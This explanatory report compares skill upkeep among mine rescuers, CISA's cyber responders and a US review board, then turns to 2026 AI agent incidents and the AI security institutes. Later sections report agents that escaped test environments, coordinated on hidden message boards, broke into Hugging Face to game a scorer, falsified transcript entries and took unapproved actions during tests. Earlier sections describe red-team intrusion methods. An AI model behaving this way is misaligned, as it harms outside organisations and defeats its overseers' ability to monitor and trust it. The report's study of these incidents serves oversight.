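Drills teach equipment and fixed procedures well if people practice the complete task. The Bureau's researchers found that the mouthpiece caused 38 of 86 failures in one sample of miners, and that miners who had inserted one in training failed at this step less often. But even complete donning practice doesn't teach miners what it is like to breathe through the device. *Expectations Vs. Experience* reports interviews with 48 miners who had escaped fires, none of whom had ever worn a self-rescuer before. Many took out the mouthpiece and breathed the air around them because they hadn't known that breathing through the device would be hard and get harder. Rescue teams learn this in their two hours under oxygen every two months.

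Drills also preserve teamwork, but only among the people who drill together. The 2008 exercise showed that explorers who know each other's habits may still not know the people giving them orders.

Contests are much weaker preparation for an emergency with an unfamiliar cause. Contest writers choose from known hazards, such as fire, flooding, bad roof and disrupted air, and make sure that the rules allow a solution. A team can practise for years without meeting a situation that its procedures don't cover. Realistic training can widen the range of conditions. Nearly 60 teams fought fires and worked in dense smoke at MSHA's academy in 2012, according to ISHN's *Mine rescue teams test skills at training academy* (2012), but instructors had designed those scenarios too.

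The same limit applies to evidence. In a contest, officials place every placard, so the team knows that each one matters. At a real accident, most of what people see is irrelevant, and the important sign may be something missing or slightly out of place. Rescuers can cope with this limit better than investigators could, because a rescuer's first task is to find people and get them out, and they can leave the cause until later. Their ordinary work also teaches them what a contest in a gymnasium cannot, since someone who walks through the same tunnels every week is more likely to notice that a door is open when it should be shut.

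## Government cyber responders: searching networks and testing defences between intrusions

Specialists who respond to break-ins on computer networks can look for emergencies that nobody has noticed, whereas mine rescuers have to wait for a fire. Intruders try to stay hidden, sometimes for months, so a network that seems quiet may already be compromised. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) does much of this searching. Congress created it in 2018 to protect civilian federal networks, coordinate the response to attacks and help operators of critical infrastructure, such as water and power systems.

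Cyber responders' skills probably go out of date faster than those of accident investigators, epidemiologists or mine rescuers. Attackers can change their tools as soon as defenders learn to recognise the old ones, whereas a light aircraft or a coal mine changes little in a year.

### What CISA's staff do between intrusions

Four kinds of work could keep CISA's responders in practice. The table's last two columns are judgements based on the nature of the work.

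| Work | What staff do | What it practises for a real intrusion | Can it wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat hunt | Search a network for an intruder whom nobody has detected | Most of the investigation, without the time pressure | Yes, but the network may delete old records meanwhile |
| Red team exercise | Play the attacker against a real organisation, with legal authority | How attackers think, and afterwards how to detect them | Only after the team has secured or removed its way in |
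| Advisories | Publish attackers' methods and the remedies | Analysis and clear explanation | Yes, but a late warning is worth less |
| Joint drills | Rehearse a response with other bodies | Working with the people who will share the decisions | Yes |

In 2025 CISA triaged (sorted by urgency) more than 30,000 incidents, or about 82 a day, published over 1,600 products and blocked 2.62 billion connections, according to HSToday's *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Releases 2025 Year in Review*. Software must do nearly all of the blocking, and sorting an incident takes far less skill than investigating one. The totals don't include the number of hunts and exercises each responder joins in a year, which would be a better guide to skill. They are also difficult to compare between years because CISA changes its objectives annually, as Ribeiro notes in *CISA 2025 Year in Review focuses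 on driving security and resilience*.

There are far fewer than 1,600 full advisories a year. CISA lists seven between mid-October 2024 and early April 2025, a little over one a month. Two describe ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Another, published in November 2024, lists the flaws that attackers used most often in 2023. Such a list helps organisations that still haven't fixed old flaws, but it teaches responders little about current attacks.

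Some drills prepare for an event with a fixed date, which should make it harder for managers to keep putting them off. The 2027 budget request includes about $4.9 million for security planning, including exercises, for the 2028 Los Angeles Olympics, according to Nextgov's *Trump proposes cutting CISA election security program in FY27 budget* (2026).

### A hunt that found no intruder

An American critical infrastructure organisation invited CISA to hunt for signs that an intruder had been in its network. CISA and the Coast Guard, whose analysts had helped, published the results in July 2025 (CISA, 2025). Hunters start with a plan that lists the techniques attackers are known to use, then look for the traces each technique would leave on individual computers, on the network, in industrial control systems and in cloud services.

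The team found no sign of an intruder, but it found several weaknesses that would let one move through the network. Many workstations shared administrator passwords, which the organisation had stored as readable text in its scripts. With the organisation's permission, the team used one of these passwords to log in to a workstation and connect from there to another. Ordinary office accounts could also reach the part of the network that controls physical equipment, where an attack could injure people. The published advice lists remedies in order of importance, starting with encrypted storage for passwords.

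The hunters couldn't complete their plan, partly because the organisation kept poor logs, the automatic records of what happens on each machine. Workstations didn't send their logs to the central system, the logs left out the details of commands, and the organisation didn't keep them long enough. Nobody had established what normal activity looked like either. An intruder who logged in with a stolen password and used only the network's own tools could have escaped notice, so finding no intruder is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds.

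Hunting for intruders gives people practice with irrelevant and missing evidence, which a mine rescue contest does not. Hunters see mostly harmless activity and have to judge what gaps in the records mean. The work is useful even when there is no intruder, because the organisation learns what to repair.

Threat hunters get poor feedback. If they find nothing, they may never learn whether the network was clean or they missed something. Red team exercises give better feedback because the people playing the attacker know exactly what they did.

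### Attacks with permission

In 2023 CISA's red team spent about eight months on an exercise against a large civilian federal agency. The law lets CISA test federal systems without notice, and the agency's defenders didn't know about the exercise at first. According to CISA, the team behaved like a foreign government's hackers for roughly five months, then spent the last three working openly with the defenders to fix what it had found.

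The team got in through a web server that the agency had left without a security update for three months, and separately through a deceptive email to an employee. It found carelessly stored passwords for powerful accounts, including two that nobody had changed in over eight years. With these it took control of the agency's main network and crossed into another organisation's. The defenders noticed nothing, even when a fault in the team's software generated eight gigabytes of traffic in one afternoon. Late in the first phase, the team tried a wider range of methods, some of them cruder, to see whether the defenders would notice.

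The team had told its contacts at the agency about the outdated server soon after getting in. The agency still took more than two weeks to install the update, and didn't investigate the affected machines thoroughly. The delay was risky because CISA found that an unknown outsider had exploited the same flaw.

CISA published four lessons. The agency had too few controls to prevent or detect an attack, and it collected, kept and analysed its logs poorly. Bureaucracy and scattered teams slowed the defenders. They also relied too heavily on lists of known signs of attack, such as file names used by earlier attackers.

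The fourth lesson is that a list of known signs goes out of date once attackers change their files, while knowledge of how a network normally behaves stays useful until the network changes. In the second phase, the team therefore helped the agency write checks for unusual behaviour. The team also separated its own traces from activity it couldn't explain, which might have come from a real attacker. This is very close to an investigator's work, and the team had left its traces in the logs so that the defenders could practise on them too.

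In August 2026 CISA published accounts of two exercises that show how much the defenders matter. It ran them at the same time, with nearly identical methods, at a government services organisation and a water utility. At the first, security software raised alerts, but the staff didn't respond effectively (eWeek, *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure*, 2026). They learned of the attack only when CISA told them (Paganini, *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, 2026). At the utility, three employees clicked on malicious links, and the defenders cut off the three computers within two, ten and 20 minutes.

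CISA then asked the utility to let the team back in so that the exercise could continue. The defenders had quickly closed off the first route, but the rest of the system was still unsafe. Once inside, the team took control of the network and reached the utility's cloud accounts.

WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) attributes the difference to the utility's knowledge of its own normal activity and its defenders' authority to act quickly. The other organisation's staff faced thousands of routine alerts and weren't sure who could make decisions. This explanation fits the lessons of 2023, but the two organisations may have differed in many other ways.

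The exercises mainly train the red team and the client's defenders. CISA's investigators benefit only if they take turns on the red team or study its results. The paired design could also test the investigators. A red team could hide in two similar networks, and CISA could time how long two groups of investigators took to find it. This would resemble testing EIS officers with a staged outbreak, which nobody has yet done.

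CISA has published other exercises, including one in February 2023 at a large infrastructure organisation with mature defences. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (November 2024) describes another, which CISA carried out at the organisation's request. Organisations also requested the two exercises of August 2026, according to Security Magazine's *Red Team Discoveries Support Organizations in Assessing Risk* (2026). CISA can always practise on federal networks, but private organisations can refuse, so it needs the trust of utilities and companies to practise on theirs.

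### Britain's search with frontier AI

The UK's Government Cyber Coordination Centre ran a series of internal hackathons in which staff used frontier AI models (the most capable available) to search public sector software for flaws. According to Infosecurity Magazine, they found more than 400, which the government then patched. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports over 1,000 flaws found and patched in two pilot programmes, which may include the 400.

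In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a central monitoring service had helped cut the time taken to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. Faster repair is valuable, as the American agency's slow update showed. But repair time falls both when staff fix dangerous flaws sooner and when the service starts reporting many trivial flaws that take an afternoon to fix, and the minister's figures don't separate the two. The US government has since required federal agencies to fix certain particularly dangerous flaws within three days, which is a limit for the worst cases rather than a typical time.

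These searches give responders steady work and help keep their skills from becoming outdated. Staff see what a new model can do to real systems, and attackers may soon have similar models. A hackathon is also easy to schedule around emergencies, and the flaws it finds are worth fixing even apart from the practice.

Using a model to find flaws in hackathons probably does less to prevent skill fade. Staff practise checking the model's claims and repairing the software, but they get less practice at finding flaws themselves. They also don't practise tracing an intruder who has already used a flaw, so a team that relied on hackathons alone could become very good at fixing flaws without being able to tell who had exploited them.

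It is too early to judge what the British programme has prevented. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that AI tools for monitoring and repair have produced their strongest results in pilots or controlled settings, not in broad use. The minister thought AI agents would probably breach the country's defences, and the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions came the following month.

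### A review board without steady work

The United States also tried a body with nothing to do between major incidents. The Biden administration created the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to investigate major cyber incidents and make recommendations. Its part-time members were government officials and private experts, including Chris Krebs, the first head of CISA, who was then an executive at the security company SentinelOne.

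According to Gizmodo, the board investigated Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software; a hacking group called Lapsus$; and a 2023 break-in to Microsoft Exchange email accounts. That is about one inquiry a year. A fourth inquiry concerned Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked hacking group that had broken into at least nine telecommunications companies.

On 20 January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board, while the board's Salt Typhoon inquiry was still under way. The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* reports that the department's memo cited the misuse of resources and a need to put national security first, and invited the members to reapply. Because the memo applied to every committee, it was not a criticism of the board's design in particular.

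Defenders of the board objected mainly to the loss of independent advice. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin, who had worked with two of the department's other committees, calls the dismissals dangerous in *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025). He expected the replacements to tell the department what it wanted to hear. Vasquez (2025) describes the board as technical and non-partisan, and Brookings argues that disbanding it derailed the Salt Typhoon inquiry.

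Because the board was part-time, it cost little between inquiries, and its members' ordinary jobs kept them up to date. But a member from industry might have to judge a competitor or a customer, and one inquiry a year gave the group little practice at investigating together. The board also reviewed only a few famous cases, so it couldn't find a pattern across many minor ones, as the NTSB did with the Cessnas.

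The design also made the inquiry easy to stop. The review board's members did the investigating themselves, so their dismissal left nobody assigned to finish it. The NTSB's investigators, by contrast, could still collect evidence and write drafts if the agency lost its five Board members.

### Fewer people for preventive work

CISA had plenty of steady work but was still cut. About 1,000 people, nearly a third of its staff, had left by June 2025 (Geller, *CISA workforce cut by nearly one-third so far*, 2025). Around 600 of them took a second buyout offer, and almost all the senior officials left, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. The government also dismissed probationary employees (usually recent hires), including members of the red teams (Bhakta, *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing*, 2026).

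The administration's 2027 budget request would eliminate 867 positions at CISA and leave 2,865, according to Cybersecurity Dive, but many of the eliminated positions were probably already empty. If the 1,000 people who left were nearly a third of the workforce, CISA went from a little over 3,000 employees to a little over 2,000. It could therefore hire several hundred people and stay within the new limit.

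The request would protect threat hunting more than the contacts that lead private organisations to invite the hunters in. CISA's regional offices, whose advisers visit utilities and local governments, would lose $42 million. The part of the agency that handles threat hunting, training support and vulnerabilities would lose $15.2 million, but Nextgov reports that the request keeps money for threat hunting and analysis tools.

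A funding dispute stopped much of the preventive work before Congress had considered any of this. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, shut down from 14 February to 30 April 2026, according to GovCIO Media's *DHS Budget Targets Cyber Workforce, Counter-Drone Capabilities*. Days before the shutdown, CISA's acting director, Gottumukkala (2026), told Congress that the law would let staff respond to imminent threats and run the operations centre, but not write new security advice or build new technical tools, and that security assessments, training and exercises would be delayed.

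Semafor's *Hackers hit Patel email while cyber defenses weakened by shutdown* reported that by late March the agency had sent home 60% of its workforce, and that the new acting director, Nick Andersen, said it was largely limited to answering imminent threats. The same month, hackers wiped 200,000 devices at the medical company Stryker. The shutdown rules allowed emergency response but suspended the work that keeps responders ready for it. The shutdown lasted nearly eleven weeks, almost as long as the gap in the breathing-apparatus studies. Investigative skill may fade more slowly, and many of CISA's responders were still working, but a team can't expect to miss that much practice without any effect.

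In August 2026 managers told CISA's regional staff to stop offering six free assessments, which covered subjects such as ransomware and the ability to keep services running in a crisis. CISA said the change would remove redundancy, and directed operators to a shorter set of security goals with its own questionnaire. Jeff Greene, a former head of CISA's cybersecurity division, told Cybersecurity Dive that the assessments and goals complement each other, because the assessments measure an organisation's current security and the goals help it decide where to concentrate.

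The assessments consisted of interviews and questionnaires, so ending them takes little investigative practice away from the responders. The larger loss may be familiarity, because an adviser who has spent a day with a utility's staff knows whom to call when something goes wrong, and they know whom to invite in. In CyberScoop's *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same*, people who work with CISA said that organisations were already turning to consultants and industry alliances instead, though some of those interviewed were optimistic about the agency's future.

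Nobody has measured what the cuts did to hunts and exercises. In August 2026 five Democratic members of Congress asked the GAO to find out, noting that little was known about the effect on CISA's programmes, according to ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns’*. CISA still published accounts of a hunt in July 2025 and of the paired exercises in August 2026, so the work continued, but these publications don't show how much of it CISA did.

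The government has since started hiring again. In November 2026 the White House said that CISA had added more than 200 people and expected over 400 more in the coming months. That would make about 600 new staff, which the homeland security secretary said in June was probably the number the agency needed, but it is well short of the 1,000 who left. In September some 250 prospective employees were still waiting for security clearance, and they can't practise on the networks they will have to defend until they get it. James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, has warned that former staff will be hard to win back after officials publicly criticised the agency and pushed people out.

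## The AI incidents of 2026 and the work they demanded

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to take many steps with little supervision. In 2026 some attackers used agents to break into computer networks, and cyber responders can treat those cases much like any other intrusion. Other agents broke into somebody else's systems while a company was training or testing them, although nobody had told them to. These were agent incidents, which are events in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed or authorised. Investigators of an agent incident have to explain why the agent behaved as it did, as well as how it got in.

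### What happened, and when people found out

The table lists the main cases disclosed between July and early December 2026. A dash marks a missing date.

| Case | Happened | Discovered | Disclosed | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breached three organisations during tests | From April | – | 30 July | Agent incident |
| OpenAI agents edited a wiki and posted on text-sharing sites | May to July (wiki) | Outsiders, by 9 September | 9 September | Agent incident |
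| OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal | June | – | September | Agent incident |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 8–13 July | Hugging Face by 16 July, OpenAI on 20 July | 16 and 21 July | Agent incident |
| Agents escaped from test environments at Meta and Google, once each | – | – | By October | Agent incident |
| Breach of personal data in Spain, attributed to an agent | – | – | By 16 September | Unclear |
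| Agents entered Anthropic's business systems | – | – | By 28 October | Unclear |
| Intruder used agents against Chainalysis | – | – | 30 October | Attack by people |
| Attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions | Late November | By 27 November | 27 November | Attack by people, probably with AI |
| Agent tried to steal cloud credentials from Perplexity | – | – | December | Unclear |

The Medicare portal publishes statistics, and The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reports no sign of patient records among the files. TechRadar dates the break-in to June. It also lists the Meta and Google escapes and reports that the same outside firm, Irregular, was evaluating the agents in multiple cases. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) traces the first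 group of breaches to misconfigured tests going back to April, so at least one took about three months or more to become public. In July, an agent also misbehaved at a government tester, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), during a test with live internet access.

The people running the agents often didn't notice. CTech reports that Anthropic acknowledged it would have found the problem sooner by watching its test logs in real time. Outside researchers found the wiki, a chemistry site built by a high school teacher, where agents made close to 30 edits to help each other with tasks. Fortune (2026) also reports that agents requested one Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times, which left their queries and somebody's access key in a public log.

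IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes the security company Manifold's list of 59 publicly reported agent incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version. The median depends on what counts as the first action. For example, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack 13 days after its agents reached the internet on 8 July, but 70 days after an agent posted the first message on an unauthorised message board on 12 May.

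An AI response team would sometimes have to investigate who ran the agents and what they asked for before it knew whether a case was its own. Townsend (2026), in *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator*, describes a case in Spain in which an agent allegedly logged in, found a weakness and reached personal data without a person directing each step. Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, describes agents that got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software. *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Perplexity blocked its attacker, but related attacks obtained cloud credentials at two other companies.

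### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July OpenAI was testing two models, one of them for internal research only, on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and meant to keep the agents off the internet. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. The agents left each other messages in a shared library of software packages, found a way online and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI sets out its staff's responses in a technical report of 26 August:

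| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert led to an ExploitGym run that was using the library to exchange messages | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | The library had crashed, and somebody or something had taken administrator control of it | Took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked credentials; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
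| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced an intrusion the day before | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about OpenAI's own data |
| 19 July | Another alert showed unusual activity in the library | Investigated |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials were among files that agents had stored outside OpenAI | Contacted Hugging Face, blocked ExploitGym and removed the agents' accounts |
| 21 July | | Told the public |

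Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because an intruder had taken them. It had also found the name of OpenAI's library and the same outside storage account in its own records. Together, the two companies could make the connection more firmly than either could have alone.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. When the 27 June alert came, responders were watching a hacking test, in which they would expect some hacking, so the warning was less clear then than it looks now. They also lacked knowledge that colleagues had. An internal team had seen agents using a message board in late May, and researchers later told investigators that the models had tended to set up such boards since at least that month. OpenAI says the board's significance wasn't apparent to the leaders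 responsible for incident response. A responder who had worked with those models that spring might have treated the messages as the main finding.

### Three investigators and 1,300 transcripts

OpenAI investigated with help from the security company CrowdStrike and published a 37-page report. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face published its account on 29 July, with code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI also invited in two research organisations, METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. The two organisations published a joint 91-page report.

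METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the joint team worked. It had three people, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They accepted no payment, but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They read two main bodies of material:

- about 1.2 million entries from the message board, which they pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files;
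- about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem.

They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could ask for more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves.

Most transcripts ran to many millions of tokens, or word fragments. Even at two million each, one person would need more than seventy years of full-time work to read the whole set. The investigators therefore had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts, and checked extracts by hand. The model's filters against helping with hacking hindered the analysis of a hack until OpenAI gave the investigators a version without them. OpenAI also increased the amount of text they could process per minute tenfold between the first and third visits.

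OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. The investigators began it with about 80 transcripts and received about 200 more before it ended. They received the full message board only late on the last day, and they told OpenAI they could draw no confident conclusions. On the second visit they had 285 transcripts and tested whether these covered the attack. They took a random sample of messages, found 15 about Hugging Face, and looked in the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They found three of the agents. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then collected a larger set of transcripts.

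The investigators traced 100 random messages and concluded that the larger set contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Without this check, they might have described a third of the attack as nearly all of it. EIS officers test disease surveillance systems in much the same way.

OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, agreed on seven questions with them, and could redact anything that wasn't public. It allowed the public report to include 30 verbatim extracts from chains of thought, compared with more than 100 in the private version. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions without a note saying so. METR also says it worried that a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some drafting decisions, though it stands by its findings.

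### What they could not establish

The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They could explain much less about why the models were prone to behave like this. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model that did most of the damage. This was sensible containment, but it prevented the investigators from running the obvious experiment of giving fresh copies the same tasks with one change, such as removing the impossible ones. The agreed questions also didn't cover how training produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other conditions. Shortly before the investigation was agreed, METR had called for outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause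 investigations*.

The records were also less trustworthy than the logs that cyber responders usually read. Agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. At least 96 transcripts contained such falsified entries, all small and obvious tests. The investigators found no subtler falsification but couldn't rule it out. By 19 July agents also had administrator access to the system holding the message board, and OpenAI made its copy the next day.

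The AI agents that the investigators used to analyse transcripts also made mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, and one described a deceptive change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the investigators used for the analysis, had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but doubted that they would have noticed.

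Even so, the access changed the explanation. The common account in late July was that the agents wanted the answers to the test (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's transcripts showed that within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could pass off those answers as honest ones. Hugging Face's logs recorded what the agents took, but the evidence of their motive was in the transcripts.

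### The skills that the work used

The first four skills below are general, and the other four depend on knowing current models. The division is a judgement based on the published accounts.

| Skill | What it involved in July and August | Depends on knowing the current model? |
|---|---|---|
| Securing evidence | Preserving the library's storage and the files agents had stored elsewhere before rebuilding systems | Little |
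| Testing whether the evidence is complete | Tracing random messages to the agents that wrote them | Little |
| Reconstructing a timeline | Estimating when each action happened and checking the method against 20 exact times | Little |
| Dealing with affected parties | Comparing stolen credentials with Hugging Face, and reporting flaws to the library's developer | Little |
| Reading very large agent logs | Making sense of the shorthand that agents used with each other | Heavily |
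| Directing AI analysts | Knowing which mistakes the reading model tends to make | Heavily |
| Re-running models | Repeating a task under changed conditions, which the team couldn't do with the main model | Heavily |
| Judging explanations of behaviour | Deciding what the agents were trying to achieve | Partly |

A threat hunter at CISA or a recorder specialist at the NTSB could already do much of the general work. A new model doesn't make these skills useless, and a team could practise them on old incidents.

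Skills that depend on a particular model go out of date. The joint team first thought that "PHASEONE", a word used throughout the messages, meant a stage of a project. It learned only on its third visit that the word was usually the name of one coordinating agent. A team could learn one group of agents' shorthand thoroughly and find that it doesn't help with the next group.

Reading chains of thought, which gave the best evidence of motive in July, may be losing value in the same way. By early September, OpenAI's tests of its next leading model, Astra, had found a substantial decline in how much the chain of thought can reveal about potential misbehaviour, according to Fortune (2026). An investigator who had learned in August to rely on that evidence would have needed to relearn within weeks how far to trust it.

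Judging explanations takes both general investigative skill and knowledge of the model involved. Experienced investigators from other fields, such as plane crashes, would already be practised at looking for evidence against their favourite theory, and agent incidents require the same discipline. They would still need to know whether the model often cheats on impossible tasks or whether the behaviour was new.

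### Whether AI still has quiet periods

Agent incidents now come often enough to give a team routine cases. Manifold's list averages about four a month. If each took the 18 person-days that the joint team spent at OpenAI, a year's incidents would occupy about four people full time, not counting time to write reports. Most cases would need far less work than the Hugging Face attack did, but the list includes only incidents that became public.

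OpenAI's notices suggest that many small cases lie behind the public ones. By 26 September it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents (TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*, 2026). Four Australian government bodies were among them, according to Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*. One training run can reach many organisations, so the figure doesn't mean there were 100 separate incidents. The activity came to light in a review of roughly 50 petabytes of data, which OpenAI expected to take months (CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*). A response team could work through that backlog between emergencies and pause when one occurs, provided that nobody deletes the records in the meantime.

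Attacks by people are increasing too. On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that November had brought more AI-assisted cyberattacks than the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The article gives no totals, and part of the increase may come from investigators getting better at recognising when attackers have used AI. But the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber security agency, also reported a marked rise since September. It found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses faster, more persistently and more cheaply.

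The best-known of these attacks hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British benefits and state pensions. On 27 November it took some online services offline after finding an intrusion, and called in the NCSC and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre (*Temporary disruption to some DWP online services*, 2026). Payments continued. Three days later, Burnham told MPs that the speed and nature of the attack suggested that AI tools had enabled it, and he ordered an urgent investigation and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The AI explanation remains a suspicion, because the government hasn't publicly identified the attacker or the tools (IBTimes UK, *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*). By 2 December the department had restored the main platform for Universal Credit, Britain's main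 working-age benefit, and had found no evidence that customers' data was lost.

An attack like this is mostly work for cyber responders, who have to expel the intruder and restore the services. AI specialists could help them decide whether the pattern of activity looks like an agent's, and perhaps which model was behind it. They would have no disobedience to explain, because as far as anybody knows the agent did what its operators wanted. Counting every AI-assisted attack as demand for an AI response team would therefore greatly overstate its workload and turn the team into a smaller copy of the cyber agencies.

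Quiet periods probably still exist for agent incidents. As of 1 October, the Hugging Face attack was still the most severe of its own incidents that OpenAI had identified. The joint report on the attack came out on 26 August, and none of the agent incidents disclosed by early December clearly called for a response as large as the one to that attack. But OpenAI would have described most of the period from 8 to 19 July as quiet, while its agents were breaking into another company.

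## What the British and American AI institutes do between incidents

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US government's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) already employ people who study how the newest AI models behave. The American body was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026, when the Trump administration adopted "super intelligence" as its official term for AI. Neither institute is a standing response team. Their staff normally test frontier models, write guidance and advise government, and only some of that work would prepare them to investigate an agent incident.

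### Testing models at AISI

Britain's AI Security Institute reports that it has over 100 technical staff, including people who held senior jobs at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They monitor AI development, evaluate risks to national security and public safety, research safeguards and brief policymakers. According to the Greek news article *ΗΠΑ* (Reporter.gr), the government set up the institute in 2023 and allotted it £240 million in 2025, and its yearly budget is about £66 million. That is up to £660,000 per technical employee, so much of the money must pay for other things, such as computing and grants to outside researchers.

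Testing is the best-known part of the work. Developers give AISI their models before release under voluntary agreements, and staff measure what the models can do and how well their safeguards hold. In December 2025 AISI published a report on its first two years of tests. Models completed about half of the apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2025, up from under 9% in 2023, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI's testers also looked for "universal jailbreaks", general methods for getting around a model's safety rules. They found one within minutes in one generation of models but needed several hours in a later one, so a tester who had stopped work between the two would have come back expecting a much easier job. Every system they tested still had some weakness.

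The table gives a judgement of how AISI's main kinds of work would help in an agent incident.

| Work | What it practises | Can it wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models before release | Running a new model many times, reading its records, telling a habit from a fluke | Hardly, because the developer sets the release date |
| Looking for ways round safeguards | Knowing how a current model fails | Yes, once the model is on sale |
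| Longer studies, such as one on how AI models persuade people | Analysis and clear writing | Yes |
| Advice to ministers | Explaining uncertain findings to people who have to act | No, and an emergency brings more of it |

Pre-release testing is the best preparation for incidents, but it is also the hardest work to interrupt. If AISI puts a test aside for six weeks, the model may be released before anyone returns to it. An agent incident could easily happen during a test, because developers' agents have misbehaved while the developers were training and testing new models, and AISI is busy with those models at the same time.

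Testing also leaves out much of an investigation. Testers write the task, set up the computers and keep the records, so they know what they asked the model to do and where to look for the result. An investigator arrives at another company after an incident and has to ask for evidence without knowing what exists, as the outside team did after the Hugging Face attack. AISI's staff would get little practice from their tests at doing this or at dealing with a victim who wants to know what the agent took.

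### When AISI's own test became an incident

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI got some unplanned practice at investigation when agents it was testing took actions it hadn't approved, and the testers had to work out what had happened. In August the institute announced that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unapproved actions during evaluations. These included attacks on websites and attempts to insert malicious code, Reporter.gr reports. AISI described "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

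This was better training than a drill because nobody had planned the surprise. It was also easier than most investigations. AISI had designed the test, so it knew what the agents were supposed to do and didn't have to negotiate with another organisation for a description of the set-up. But its staff were partly investigating their own arrangements. An institute in this position needs an outsider to check its explanation, just as the NTSB would not let an airline determine the probable cause of its own crash.

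An investigator with access to the model can also try to reproduce the behaviour, but this may take many runs. Participants in a US government workshop in May 2026 pointed out that an AI system may respond differently under similar conditions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Suppose an agent attacks an outside website in 5% of runs. The chance of seeing no attack in *n* runs is 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at 59 runs. An investigator who repeats the task ten times would see no attack about 60% of the time, and might wrongly conclude that the original event was a fluke. To test whether a changed instruction stops the behaviour, the investigator needs a second large set of runs. AISI's testers routinely repeat runs like this, so they should be better at it than a cyber responder who has never measured a model's behaviour.

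### Losing and regaining the newest models

AISI depends on the consent of developers, nearly all of them American, and on the attitude of the American government. Both became less certain in 2026.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June | The United States temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
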